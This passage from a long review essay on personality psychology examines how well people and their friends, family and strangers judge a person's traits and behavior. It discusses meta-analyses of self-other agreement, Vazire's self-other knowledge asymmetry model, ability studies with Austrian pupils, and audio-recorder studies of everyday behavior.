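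The length of the relationship doesn't explain the pattern either. Parents had known the target for a median of about 18 years and friends for about three, but both groups agreed with the target about equally well. Spouses agreed with the target considerably more than parents did, especially on extraversion (.63 against .45). Connelly and Ones suggest that parents may see their children too favorably, remember them as they used to be, or rarely see them with people their own age. Many of the targets were undergraduates, who may have been changing quickly.

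Intimacy makes the most difference for emotional stability and openness, the traits hardest to see from outside. It adds less for extraversion, which even strangers can see. Connelly and Ones also say that intimacy improves accuracy only minimally for agreeableness, and suggest that how agreeable raters find someone depends on how much they like that person. Their table only partly supports them. A friend is just .08 more accurate than a colleague on agreeableness, compared with .24 on emotional stability. But a family member is .38 more accurate than a stranger on agreeableness, a larger gain than for extraversion.

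These people weren't randomly assigned to be spouses or colleagues, and Connelly and Ones had two raters judge how intimate each type of relationship usually is instead of measuring intimacy in each pair. Kurtz and Sherker (2003) came closer to an experiment by following roommates who hadn't known each other before moving in together. After two weeks, the roommates' ratings of each other matched self-ratings about as well as those of colleagues or incidental acquaintances do, except on conscientiousness. By week 15, agreement had reached the level of friends or family, regardless of how well the roommates got on. Living with someone therefore seems to help even without affection. But the roommates had also spent a lot of time together by then, so the study can't separate the effect of seeing someone's private life from the effect of more contact.

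People close to a target may also agree more with his self-ratings because they have heard him describe himself many times. A wife who rates her husband as anxious because he has told her so for ten years will agree with him whether or not he is right.

### Results from later samples

Zola, Condon and Revelle (2021), in *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, collected 1,554 informant reports on 921 people. They found self-informant correlations between .63 and .72 for every Big Five trait except openness (.42), while informants agreed with one another at only .29 to .35. These two sets of figures can't be directly comparable. Applying Connelly and Ones's correction to the lowest of the four self-informant correlations and the highest informant agreement gives .63/√.35, or 1.06, and no correlation can exceed 1. One set may include a correction that the other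 doesn't, or the people with several informants may differ from the rest. The people rated had also chosen to seek ratings, and participants who sought or gave them were more open and agreeable than average.

A harder test of the idea that people and observers disagree about evaluative traits comes from Rico-Bordera, Pineda and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the dark personality traits with observer reports*. They combined 24 studies of three traits that almost nobody would want to admit to:

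- psychopathy (impulsive, antisocial, low in empathy)
- narcissism (grandiose, self-admiring)
- Machiavellianism (manipulative, focused on personal gain)

Self-ratings and observers' ratings of these traits correlated .47, .44 and .41 respectively. Agreement on psychopathy and Machiavellianism was higher when the observer knew the person better, as it is for the Big Five. People may still understate how manipulative they are, and a correlation wouldn't show this if they all did it equally.

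Blatný and colleagues had 28 class teachers in the Czech city of Brno rate 296 pupils, who were about 12 at the start and also rated themselves. The correlation between teacher ratings and self-ratings, averaged over four rounds six months apart, was .42 for extraversion in both boys and girls. For neuroticism it was .01 for boys and .08 for girls, so the teachers essentially couldn't tell which pupils considered themselves anxious. Agreement didn't change substantially between rounds. This fits the view that more contact isn't enough to improve agreement, although schoolchildren may be unusually good at hiding their worries from teachers.

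### Whether people flatter themselves

These correlations could be high even if everyone overrated themselves. To test for this, Kim, Di Domenico and Connelly (2019), in *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, compared people's average self-rating with the average rating informants gave them. Across 152 samples and 33,033 people, they found almost no difference. The average gap (δ) was −.038 standard deviations, or about .02 points on a five-point questionnaire where scores have a standard deviation of .6.

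This is strong evidence against the claim that people generally see their own personalities more favorably than the people around them do. If anything, people may be modest about themselves. Körner and Schütz, citing the same meta-analysis, report that informants rated targets more favorably than the targets rated themselves on some aspects of neuroticism, conscientiousness and extraversion. In their own study, *Friends Know Us Even When They Are Different From Us* (2023), 190 pairs of friends rated themselves and each other, and the friends' ratings were more favorable than the self-ratings on all five traits.

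However, comparing average self-ratings with observers' ratings can't show that self-ratings are free of flattery. Friends like the person they rate, and that person has often chosen them for the study. If a woman and her friends all overrate her kindness by half a point, their ratings won't differ. Strangers have less reason to be kind, and Kim and colleagues found a moderate difference only for strangers, who rated people lower than people rated themselves. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that people are critical of those they don't know. It could also be that strangers are the only neutral judges in the study and the difference reflects self-flattery. The averages alone can't show which interpretation is right.

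An average can also hide large errors in both directions. In the gym example, the friend's predictions were right on average but barely distinguished one person from another. So averages alone don't support the conclusion in Florida Tech's *373 Self-Report Accuracy*, a short summary of the meta-analysis, that "How we view ourselves is how others view us!"

A difference between average self-ratings and average observer ratings isn't always a sign of vanity. Blatný and colleagues found that pupils rated themselves as more extraverted and more open than their teachers did, which may reflect a wish to look good. But the girls also rated themselves as more neurotic than their teachers did, by about a third of a standard deviation. A more likely explanation for this than vanity is that the girls knew about worries their teachers hadn't seen.

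### Why agreement doesn't show who is right

If self-ratings and a friend's ratings correlate .50 and their errors are unrelated, each could correlate .71 with the true trait, as in the earlier example. But the self-ratings could also correlate perfectly with the trait and the friend's ratings only .50, or the other way around.

Even high agreement may say little about accuracy if the raters share the same errors. Two strangers' ratings of a target's agreeableness correlate at .33, but a stranger's rating correlates with the target's own at only .12. Connelly and Ones suspect that strangers agree partly because they have watched the same few minutes of behavior and hold the same stereotypes. Friends can also share the target's errors if they assume the target resembles them. Körner and Schütz found some evidence of this for conscientiousness, where people's self-ratings correlated .23 with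 their ratings of their friends. Because the friends really were somewhat alike (.26), this assumption made the ratings roughly correct even though it didn't come from knowledge of the friend. Multiplying the two correlations suggests that it added only about .06 to the agreement between friends and targets.

Low agreement doesn't prove that anyone is wrong. McCrae and colleagues (1998) gave couples a personality questionnaire about themselves and each other, then interviewed them about the items on which they disagreed. Most often, the partners had read the item differently or had different incidents in mind, so both could be right. Hardly any of the disagreements came from deliberate misrepresentation.

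## Which traits the self judges better and which others judge better

In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) proposed the *self-other knowledge asymmetry* (SOKA) model. It predicts whether the self or others will judge a trait more accurately, based on how easily other people can observe the trait and how good or bad it is to have. For example, if a man and his wife disagree about what he is like, his view may deserve more trust on whether he is anxious, and hers on whether he is witty.

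### What the model predicts

Vazire expects people to judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to observe, because others lack the information. She expects others to do better on highly evaluative traits, because people's motives distort their views of themselves. In the Washington University in St. Louis news release *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds*, she says it is less threatening to admit that a friend isn't brilliant than to admit it about oneself.

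For four of the traits she tested, the predictions are:

| Trait | Observability | Evaluativeness | More accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Low | Low | Self |
| Talkativeness | High | Low | Neither |
| Intelligence | Low | High | Others who know the person |
| Creativity | Low | High | Others who know the person |

*An English list of trait words*, a database for researchers, gives "intelligent" as an example of a trait that is hard to observe. The model's two principles therefore conflict over intelligence, because other people lack information about it and the person has motives to misjudge it. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova raised this kind of case in the comments under Vazire's National Humanities Center essay. Vazire replied that "evaluativeness trumps observability", a ranking without which the model would make no prediction about intelligence.

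Neubauer and Hofer (2022), in *Believing in one's abilities*, describe the model as an extension of the *Johari window*, which Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham introduced in 1955. The window sorts facts about a person into four areas:

- open (both the person and others know)
- blind spot (only others know)
- hidden (only the person knows)
- unknown (nobody knows)

Vazire's predictions place talkativeness in the open area, anxiety in the hidden area, and intelligence and creativity in the blind spot. But the window and the model don't measure quite the same thing, because a trait is in the open area if the self and others both judge it reasonably well, even if one is much more accurate.

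### The 2010 experiment

Vazire had 165 volunteers rate themselves and the strangers in their group on 40 traits. Each volunteer received ratings from four friends and up to four strangers. Vazire checked the ratings against tests and laboratory tasks.

For anxiety, she used the Trier social stress test, in which the volunteer gave a two-minute speech on camera in a cramped room. The topic was "What I like and don't like about my body". A stern experimenter said that experts would evaluate the speech and that speaking ability predicts success in life. Coders later watched the videos for signs of anxiety such as nervous movements of the hands and mouth. The other criteria were less unpleasant:

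| Traits | Criterion | More accurate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Nervous behavior during the speech | Self |
| Talkativeness, assertiveness | Behavior in a group discussion without a leader | No difference |
| Intelligence | IQ test | Friends |
| Creativity | Creativity test | Friends |

People also judged their own self-esteem better than their friends did. The strangers judged the volunteers' talkativeness and assertiveness as accurately as the friends and the volunteers themselves did. That is less surprising if the strangers made their ratings after the discussion, because they would already have seen some of the behavior used to check those ratings.

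The tie on talkativeness fits one version of Vazire's model but not the other. In the paper, others have an advantage only on evaluative traits, so the model predicts a tie on a visible, neutral trait. In her essay, however, Vazire also claims that people who know us well are better placed to judge our overt behavior, and she gives assertiveness as an example. On that version, friends should have judged talkativeness more accurately than the self, and they didn't.

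Having four friends rate each volunteer also affects the comparison. If two friends' ratings correlate .40, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of four a reliability of .73, and a single friend would be only about 74 percent as accurate as that average. So if the friends' results come from averaged ratings, they understate the self's lead over a single friend on anxiety and overstate a single friend's lead over the self on intelligence.

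Vazire's essay presents the experiment as a test of the model, but in an Association for Psychological Science article on the same work, she says she used the results to develop it. To the extent that she did, the experiment is weaker evidence for the model, because a model will naturally fit the results it was based on. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Simine Vazire*, she calls the paper "a first stab" at the problem.

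### Distortion without flattery

Kim and colleagues found almost no average difference between self-ratings and informants' ratings, and Vazire's own dissertation, *The person from the inside and outside*, even found that people saw themselves more negatively than others saw them. These findings seem to count against Vazire's view if we assume that motives make people think too well of themselves.

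But motives can bias self-views in either direction. Some people enjoy thinking they are brilliant, while others would rather expect little of themselves than risk disappointment. Vazire reports that some people in her data overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves, so that self-views of qualities like intelligence were almost unrelated to reality.

Suppose the five people from the gym example take an IQ test. Each estimates his or her own score, and their friend estimates all five. These numbers are invented too.

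| Person | Test score | Self-estimate | Friend's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 110 | 105 |
| Ben | 95 | 80 | 110 |
| Chloe | 100 | 105 | 115 |
| Dev | 105 | 110 | 120 |
| Ella | 110 | 95 | 125 |
| **Average** | **100** | **100** | **115** |

The self-estimates are correct on average, but their correlation with the test scores is 0. The friend's estimates correlate 1.00 with the scores, even though she overestimates everyone by 15 points.

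More generally, let a self-rating equal T + m, where T is the true trait and m is the push from the person's motives. If m averages zero and is unrelated to T, the ratings are right on average, but their correlation with the trait is

r = 1 / √(1 + k²)

where k is the standard deviation of m divided by the standard deviation of T. When motives vary as much between people as the trait does, k is 1 and r is .71. When they vary twice as much, r falls to .45.

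Flattering everyone equally, as the friend does, is harmful only when it pushes everyone to the top of the scale. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Who knows you best?*, Vazire says her lab mostly stopped collecting parents' ratings because they were "useless". If all parents call their child brilliant, their ratings can't be used to tell which children are.

The formula would be the same if m stood for ignorance instead of motive. Scattered self-estimates show that people are inaccurate, but not why. Vazire and Erika Carlson's *Others Sometimes Know Us Better Than We Know Ourselves* attributes some blind spots to a lack of information and others to motivated distortion. W. W. Norton's textbook gives an explanation that doesn't involve vanity. A person sees only what she decided to do, not what others would have done in her place, so she may not realize her choice was unusual.

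Some findings suggest that missing information doesn't fully explain people's errors about themselves. According to the same Association for Psychological Science release, watching themselves on videotape does little to change people's self-views, even though it gives them an observer's view, while others watching the same tape easily point out traits the person had missed. But someone with decades of evidence about himself might reasonably give little weight to a short tape. Neubauer and Hofer cite evidence that narcissistic people tend to overestimate their abilities, and that girls tend to underestimate their mathematical and visuospatial abilities. These errors are systematic, as motivated errors would be, but the girls' errors could equally come from believing a stereotype.

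### Tests of the model on abilities

Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, applied the model to six specific abilities. They tested 233 pupils aged about 14 and 215 aged about 18, from thirteen Austrian schools. The pupils rated their own abilities, and two randomly chosen classmates rated each pupil.

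In the verbal test, pupils had to say what words have in common. The numerical test used number series, and the spatial test used figures. To measure creativity, the researchers had pupils list unusual uses for an umbrella, a plastic bottle and a shoe, and judged how original the answers were. The emotional tests described difficult situations, and pupils chose among four ways of handling them.

The table shows where Neubauer and colleagues expected each ability to fall in the Johari window and how well each set of ratings correlated with the test. They averaged the two classmates' ratings.

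| Ability | Prediction | Self, age 14 | Classmates, age 14 | Self, age 18 | Classmates, age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | Open | .08 | .26 | .19 | .28 |
| Numerical | Open | .43 | .46 | .53 | .36 |
| Spatial | Blind spot | .10 | .14 | .31 | .16 |
| Creativity | Blind spot | .34 | .22 | .32 | .28 |
| Managing one's own emotions | Hidden | .37 | .02 | .39 | .13 |
| Managing others' emotions | Open | .46 | −.01 | .48 | .19 |

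If a correlation of .20 or more counts as accurate, the results matched what Neubauer and colleagues expected in both age groups for only two of the six abilities. Both pupils and their classmates could judge the pupils' numerical ability, but only the pupils themselves could judge how well they managed their own emotions.

The results for creativity conflict most clearly with Vazire's. Her volunteers' friends judged it better than the volunteers did, but here the pupils did at least as well as their classmates. Neubauer and colleagues guess that schoolchildren get more feedback about their creativity than adults do. Timing may also matter, because the pupils rated each ability immediately after taking the test for it, while Vazire's volunteers rated themselves before their tests. A pupil who had struggled to think of uses for a shoe could take that into account. Neubauer and colleagues acknowledge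 that their procedure probably gives an upper limit on self-accuracy. But rating themselves right after the test didn't help the younger pupils with verbal ability.

Numerical ability also fits the model poorly. Being good or bad at math matters a lot to many pupils, so motives should distort their self-ratings. Yet the younger pupils rated themselves about as accurately as their classmates rated them, and the older pupils rated themselves considerably more accurately than their classmates did. This is probably because pupils have received marks for years. Vazire's essay reports that small doses of feedback barely change how people see themselves, but years of marks amount to much more feedback. If regular feedback can overcome motive this well, the amount of feedback people get on a trait may matter more than how desirable the trait is.

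The results for verbal ability fit the model's general idea better than they fit Neubauer and colleagues' specific prediction. The younger pupils could barely predict how well they would do relative to others. Their classmates did somewhat better, though a correlation of .26 is still low. Neubauer and colleagues suggest this may be because teenagers' idea of verbal ability differs from a psychologist's. At 18, pupils' self-ratings correlated .48 with their classmates' ratings but only .19 with the test, as one would expect if pupils and classmates were both thinking of who speaks well in class.

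The tests used to measure emotional abilities may favor the self, so the results may support self-knowledge less strongly than they appear to. A written test measures whether a pupil can pick the wisest response, while her classmates have seen what she actually does when someone is crying. In *A Robust Negative Relationship Between Self-Reports of Social Skills and Performance Measures*, Heck, Brown and Chabris (2024) report the opposite relationship for social intelligence, with people who claim better social skills tending to score worse on performance tests. Neither result settles whether people know how good they are with others, because a written test of emotional skill is a questionable measure of how someone behaves.

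The four Johari labels can also obscure how small some differences are. For the older pupils' verbal ability, the correlation for self-judgments is .19, just below the cutoff, so the ability is classed as a blind spot instead of open. Spatial ability moves from unknown at 14 to hidden at 18.

Neubauer and Hofer found broadly similar results when they summarized this study and two later ones, which included adults and used friends, partners and strangers as judges. Verbal ability was often in the blind spot, numerical ability and creativity were often in the open area, and emotional abilities were mostly hidden. Partners and friends were often more accurate than acquaintances or strangers, which suggests that ratings by randomly chosen classmates may have been a weak test of what others know.

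The larger literatures on ability also show no obvious blind spot in how people judge themselves. Neubauer and Hofer put the usual correlation between self-estimates and objective measures at about .3. Earlier studies that Neubauer and colleagues cite found correlations of .22 to .27 between peers' ratings of intelligence and test scores. These figures come from different people and tests, so they can't establish that self-estimates are more accurate. But if peers were much better judges of intelligence in general, their ratings would probably show it here.

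### Moral traits and emotions

Honesty, kindness and fairness are among the most evaluative traits, so if the model is right, people should be poor judges of these traits in themselves. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, another commenter on Vazire's essay, guessed that people's opinions of their own moral behavior would have approximately zero correlation with how well they behave. Vazire agreed that people probably have little or no insight into their moral traits, and said her lab planned to study the question. Schwitzgebel also pointed out that moral behavior is very hard to measure, or even to place on a single scale.

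Self-ratings of intellectual humility and the "dark" traits partly agree with other people's ratings, which is some reason to think the self-ratings contain information. *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* compared self-ratings with ratings by informants who had known the person for about 14 years on average. The two correlated .47 on modesty and between .28 and .34 on the other three scales. Rico-Bordera and colleagues' meta-analysis found comparable agreement on psychopathy and the other "dark" traits. If self-ratings of these traits contained no information, this much agreement would have to come entirely from shared errors.

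Still, people and their friends seem to focus on different faults. PsyPost's *friends tend to agree on their best but not their worst* describes research in which college students named their best and worst traits in their own words, and their friends described them too. They agreed surprisingly well about the best traits. For the worst, the students tended to emphasize emotional instability, while their friends emphasized a lack of concern for others. This fits both halves of Vazire's model, since the students mentioned private distress and their friends mentioned something most people wouldn't like to admit. But students may mention their anxiety, and friends the students' selfishness, simply because those are the faults that bother them most, so the difference doesn't show who judges either trait more accurately.

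The model also has a problem with moods that people don't notice. The philosopher Daniel Haybron suggested that stress and mild depression can be hard to detect by looking inward, and that people often infer them from signs such as sleeping a lot or losing their temper. A spouse can see these signs too, perhaps more clearly, and Haybron wrote that when he really wants to know how he is doing, he asks his wife. Vazire agreed that others can see many internal traits better than the person can, but thought that this usually happens when the trait is also evaluative. Mild depression may count as evaluative, but someone could also miss it because it came on slowly.

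### Whether the evidence supports the explanation

None of the ability studies repeats Vazire's experiment with the same traits, judges and criteria. Beer and Vazire (2017) came closer in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments* by testing the model on broad traits, but they used recordings of daily life as the criterion and found modest effects. The original pattern therefore depends heavily on a single sample of 165 people.

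A sample of 165 people is small for comparing correlations. Neubauer and colleagues explain that Vazire treats a difference of more than .15 between two correlations as substantial. Suppose self-ratings correlate .15 with a criterion, friends' ratings correlate .30 with it, and the two sets of ratings correlate .40. In a sample this size, the .15 difference has a 95 percent margin of error of about .16. The experiment could easily miss a difference that Vazire would call substantial, so the tie on talkativeness doesn't show that self, friends and strangers are equally accurate.

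The choice of criteria creates a different problem, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. Vazire used ability tests for the evaluative traits and observed behavior for anxiety and talkativeness. If friends did judge intelligence and creativity better, the reason may be that these traits are evaluative or that friends are better at predicting test performance. The Austrian results for numerical ability count against the second explanation, since the pupils predicted their own test scores very well. But Vazire's experiment alone can't separate the two. Testing more traits that are both visible and evaluative, such as rudeness, would help. In her Association for Psychological Science article, Vazire reports the same pattern for attractiveness, which is highly visible, as for intelligence. But no test measures attractiveness, and using other people's opinions as the criterion would favor observers.

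Schwitzgebel suggested that the volunteers' self-ratings might have influenced their later behavior. Someone who has just described herself as anxious may make less effort to hide her nerves in the speech, partly to be consistent. Her rating would then look accurate because it helped cause the behavior it predicted. People can't raise their IQ scores to match their self-ratings in the same way, so this could explain why they judged their own anxiety well and their own intelligence badly, without invoking observability or evaluativeness.

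The results for talkativeness seem to count against this objection, because people can easily talk more or less on purpose, but the self had no advantage in judging it. Without this help, however, the self might have done worse than friends, as Vazire's essay would predict. Schwitzgebel acknowledged that reversing the order wouldn't solve the problem, because people who had just given a shaky speech would use it as evidence when rating their anxiety. Collecting the ratings months before the test might work better. Vazire didn't address the objection in her reply.

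### Traits that are both private and evaluative

The philosopher Valerie Tiberius asked about a man who condescends to everyone and strikes others as deeply insecure, but doesn't seem to know it. Insecurity is a feeling, so he should know about it better than anyone. Vazire replied that insecurity is evaluative as well as internal, and that people judge themselves less accurately on such traits. Strangers and even ordinary friends may not detect the insecurity either, so people very close to him are probably the best judges.

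This answer is plausible but hard to reconcile with the 2010 results. Vazire counts self-esteem as an internal trait and found that people judged their own more accurately than their friends did. Yet low self-esteem is nearly the same thing as insecurity, and high self-esteem is surely desirable. If self-esteem is evaluative enough for motives to distort how people judge their own, her finding contradicts the rule that evaluativeness matters more than observability. If it isn't, it's hard to see why insecurity is. Anxiety raises a milder version of the same problem, since few people want to be anxious.

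A researcher who decides how evaluative a trait is after seeing who judged it better can make almost any result fit the model. Having separate raters score each trait for observability and desirability beforehand avoids this problem. *An English list of trait words* provides such scores, which researchers could use to derive a definite prediction from the model for each trait, including those where its two principles conflict.

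John Doris, a philosopher who is more skeptical about self-knowledge, questioned how much people can know about themselves if the model is right. The best example of a neutral trait he could think of was absent-mindedness, and he doubted that the people he misses appointments with would call it neutral. If most traits that people care about are evaluative, the blind spot covers a large part of personality. Vazire accepted this and called it "a rather giant blind spot".

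A blind spot here means only that someone else judges the trait better than the person does, and it matters who that someone is. A stranger can't tell a woman whether she is insecure, and even her friends may not know.

Doris also argued that knowing oneself well in some areas is of little use unless one can tell which areas those are, since otherwise it is reasonable to doubt every self-judgment. Vazire agreed that this was a problem, but pointed to Carlson's evidence that people's confidence in their self-judgments loosely tracks their accuracy.

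## How well people and their friends predict recorded everyday behavior

Vazire's 2010 experiment compared ratings with tests and a few minutes of laboratory behavior, so it couldn't show who knows better what a person does on an ordinary weekend. She and Mehl had studied that question in 2008, using a pocket audio recorder to measure behavior independently of what participants and their informants reported.

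### From sound to a criterion

The device is called the *electronically activated recorder*, or EAR. It switches on briefly at fixed intervals, so it samples a person's day instead of recording all of it. In their second study, Vazire and Mehl turned the sound into a criterion in five steps:

1. Each student carried the recorder in a pocket or bag from Friday afternoon to Tuesday night, with a microphone clipped to the collar. During waking hours it recorded 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and the student couldn't tell when it was on.
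2. The students could then listen to their recordings and erase anything they liked. They erased fewer than one file in 10,000.
3. A team of ten research assistants coded the recordings for the student's location, activity, company and mood.
4. For each student, Vazire and Mehl calculated the percentage of usable recordings that contained each behavior. Someone on the phone in 12 of 300 recordings would score 4 percent.
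5. They correlated these percentages with how much the students, and people close to them, said the students did each thing.

The average student produced 300 usable recordings, or two and a half hours of sound. Students estimated that they wore the device for 72 percent of their waking time. They also said it had little effect on their behavior (1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5), though the study was meant to test self-reports of this kind. They mentioned the recorder in fewer than 3 percent of their recorded conversations, which is more reassuring.

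The recorder may be harder to ignore where the law requires everyone in a conversation to consent. In *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)*, a study in California, Manson and Robbins (2017) had participants wear a button with a picture of a microphone and the words "This conversation may be recorded". They also point out that people who agree to wear a recorder may differ from those who refuse.

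The coders agreed well about every behavior except reading, where their agreement was only .13, presumably because reading is nearly silent. Vazire and Mehl dropped reading, along with eating, sleeping and playing sports, which the audio recordings didn't capture adequately. They also merged time alone and time with others into one item. These changes reduced the list from 25 behaviors to 20.

### The 2008 comparison

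Eighty undergraduates took part and 79 finished. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they did each thing compared with the average person. Each student also nominated a close friend, a parent and a romantic partner, or substitutes, and 182 of these informants rated the student on the same items. Vazire and Mehl averaged the informants' ratings. They also tested a single friend's ratings for the 65 students who had a friend among the informants.

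The table shows how well each source's ratings correlated with the recordings for some of the behaviors.

| Behavior | Average share of recordings | Self | Pooled informants | One friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching TV | 16.5% | .55 | .39 | .36 |
| Listening to music | 14.9% | .40 | .34 | .26 |
| Talking on the phone | 4.0% | .37 | .40 | .32 |
| Arguing | 0.2% | .28 | −.05 | .09 |
| Crying | 0.1% | .18 | .16 | .19 |
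| Spending time with others | 33.5% | .14 | .36 | .30 |
| Attending class | 4.1% | .07 | .33 | .26 |
| Talking one-on-one | 9.1% | −.06 | .25 | .22 |
| **Average of all 20** | | **.26** | **.26** | **.23** |

Overall, the students and their informants were equally accurate. Pooling the informants' ratings added little accuracy. Agreement among informants was only .32, and by the attenuation formula a single informant's accuracy would be about .21, close to the .23 that Vazire and Mehl found for one friend. The self and a single friend are therefore nearly equal in accuracy too.

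Students' ratings of themselves were significantly more accurate than informants' ratings for arguing, while informants' ratings were significantly more accurate for attending class and talking one-on-one. People in Vazire and Mehl's survey of lay beliefs had expected self-ratings to be much more accurate for talking one-on-one, but students' ratings of how much they did this had no positive relation to how much they actually did it.

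Self-ratings and informants' ratings also each contained information the other lacked. When Vazire and Mehl predicted each behavior from one set of ratings and then added the other, the second set explained another 4 percent of the variance between students on average, whichever set came first. In a sample this size, a useless second predictor would add about 1 percentage point by chance, so the true gain is probably closer to 3 points. That is small, but the gain was statistically significant for 7 of the 20 behaviors in each order, when chance alone would produce about one.

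Correlations of .26 are probably low partly because a few days is a small sample of a person's behavior. Breil, Geukes and colleagues, in *Zooming into Real-Life Extraversion*, cite a meta-analysis of 15 studies in which people rated their own behavior repeatedly. Trait extraversion correlated .18 with how extraverted people were on one occasion and .42 with their average over many. Having raters compare the students with "the average person" probably lowered accuracy as well. Most students rated themselves above average for laughing, and their informants agreed, so neither group seems to have had a good idea of how much the average person laughs.

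### How much the tie can bear

The overall result across the 20 behaviors is much more reliable than the result for any single behavior. In a sample of 77, the difference between how well self-predictions and informants' predictions correlate with a typical recorded behavior has a 95 percent margin of error of about .24. Self-predictions did better for watching TV (by .16) and informants' predictions did better for time with others (by .22), but both differences are within that margin. Vazire and Mehl acknowledge that they had limited power to detect such differences. They found three significant differences in 20 comparisons, where about one would be expected by chance.

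The result for arguing is the least secure of the three because arguments were so rare. They appeared in 0.2 percent of recordings, so the average student, with 300 recordings, had less than one containing an argument, and even the most argumentative student had only about eight. A few quarrelsome students could have produced the whole correlation. The result also fits poorly with the idea that people are blind to their unflattering behavior, so it would be worth repeating with many more days of recording.

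The timing of the ratings may have helped both the students and their informants. Students rated themselves just before the four days of recording and could, in principle, have then acted in line with their ratings. Informants gave their ratings after the study, so any who had been with the student that weekend could draw on the recorded days. Many probably couldn't, because the students were at summer school and many informants were relatives and friends from home, who had to judge them from their behavior elsewhere. Roommates might have predicted behavior better than the students themselves did, but Vazire and Mehl didn't separate the types of informant.

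Another objection is that coders, like informants, judge a person from outside. Vazire and Mehl reply that the two tasks have little in common, since an informant sums up years of acquaintance while a coder notes what is happening in one clip. Their reply is convincing for behaviors such as watching TV, where the coder only has to notice whether a television is on. The bigger limitation is that the recorder misses silent behavior, so the tie between self and informant accuracy doesn't extend to worrying or planning.

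Vazire and Mehl tried to explain why accuracy varied between behaviors by having eight research assistants rate how desirable, observable and automatic each one was. Only desirability mattered, with informants more accurate about the more desirable behaviors. Observability made no detectable difference, contrary to what the later SOKA model would suggest, but the 20 behaviors were all audible, so few were hard to observe. Vazire and Mehl call the analysis inconclusive.

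### Trait ratings against recordings

Beer and Vazire asked raters about the Big Five traits, which is a harder way to predict behavior than asking directly about it, as with how much someone watches TV. They recorded 87 people over two days and coded their moods, their locations, how much they talked in different kinds of company, and behaviors that should reflect each trait. Both self-ratings and informants' ratings predicted the recorded behavior to some extent for most of the traits. Strangers' ratings did so only for extraversion, as one would expect if strangers can judge only traits that show quickly.

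The short recording period may partly explain the modest effects. Suppose four days of recording measure someone's usual behavior with a reliability of .70. By the Spearman-Brown formula, two days would have a reliability of .54, and a correlation of .26 would shrink to about .23. Traits also include behavior that a microphone can't pick up. For example, a conscientious person may show the trait by paying bills on time.

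Because recordings miss unspoken feelings, they are also a poor test of the SOKA model's prediction that the self judges such feelings best.

### Whether people notice their own changes

In *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?*, Sun and Vazire (2019) distinguish trait self-knowledge, which is knowing what one is generally like, from state self-knowledge, which is knowing how one is acting or feeling at a particular time. Someone can know that she is generally kind, for example, without noticing that she was short with everyone at lunch. In *A consensus statement on self-knowledge conceptualization, measurement, outcomes, and changeability*, a panel of seventeen experts later defined self-knowledge to include both stable characteristics and momentary states.

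People can misjudge how kind they are overall and still know how their kindness varies from day to day. For example, a man who always overrates his kindness can still be right that he was kinder on Monday than on Tuesday.

Sun and Vazire analyzed 2,938 observations of 248 students. Four times a day, the students reported how extraverted, agreeable, conscientious and neurotic they had been during a particular hour. They answered the agreeableness questions only if they had been around other people, according to Singal's *Most of us have some insight into our personality traits* (2018). For a week they also wore the recorder, which took a 30-second clip every nine and a half minutes from 7 a.m. to 2 a.m. At least six research assistants listened to each student's clips and rated the same four states, and their combined ratings were the criterion. Sun said in Live Science's *People Don't Know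 When They're Being Jerks* that transcribing and rating the first year's data alone took five years.

The students' reports matched the observers' ratings best for extraversion, followed by conscientiousness. The students could tell when they had been outgoing or quiet, and when they had been diligent or lazy. The match was much weaker for neuroticism and agreeableness.

A weak match may mean that the students did not know how they were behaving, or that the observers could not hear it. Sun and Vazire favor the second explanation for neuroticism, because a person can worry silently, and conclude that people probably do know how neurotic they are being. For agreeableness they lean toward the first, because kindness and rudeness consist largely of how one treats people, which listeners should be able to hear.

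The observers' agreement with one another helps a little in choosing between these interpretations. Live Science reports that real changes in the person, rather than disagreement among raters and other noise, accounted for 93 percent of the variation in their ratings of extraversion, 76 percent for conscientiousness, 73 percent for neuroticism and 62 percent for agreeableness. If these figures are reliabilities, noise in the observers' ratings would lower a perfect correlation to .96 for extraversion and .79 for agreeableness. The reduction for agreeableness is substantial, but it would be far too small to produce a match as weak as the one Sun and Vazire found.

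Agreement among the observers doesn't show that they were right, since six people who hear the same steady voice will all rate the speaker as calm. With one clip every nine and a half minutes, they also heard only about six clips, or three minutes of sound, from each hour, while the student was reporting on the full hour. The same limits applied to extraversion but may have mattered less there, because a few clips are probably enough to show whether someone is talking, even if they may not show whether she is being nice.

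Two cases in Bourque's *How others see you right now?* show how hard it can be to judge how agreeable someone is being. One student rated herself as agreeable around the time she complained, with a swear word, about a man who had left his twin sister out of his wedding. Another comforted a friend after a breakup and offered her a glass of wine, and the coders rated her as more agreeable than she rated herself. The second student does seem to have underrated herself. But the first may have been pleasant to whoever was listening and angry only on the sister's behalf, in which case her rating was reasonable.

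Students erred in both directions when judging their own agreeableness. Sun told Live Science that some thought they had been rude when observers heard them as kind and polite, and she guessed that these might be especially agreeable people with very high standards. Defensiveness can explain only the cases where students overrated themselves.

Sun and Vazire's conclusion about agreeableness is plausible, but it depends as much on an argument about what agreeableness is as on the recordings. They attribute the weak match on neuroticism to the observers, because that trait is mostly internal, and the weak match on agreeableness to the students, because that trait is mostly external. Since they used this distinction to interpret the results, the results can't count as new evidence for it. The study also had no informants, so it can't show whether a friend in the room would have noticed the rudeness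 that the student missed.

### Later work with recorders and phones

Researchers can now collect such data far more cheaply. The EAR is now a free Android app, according to *Assessing language background and experiences among heritage bilinguals*, and phones can log calls and messages without anyone listening. *Sensing sociability* used phones to track conversations, calls, texts and app use in four studies of 926 young adults. But most of the newer sensor studies relate behavior only to self-ratings, so they can test whether people know something about themselves but not whether their friends know more.

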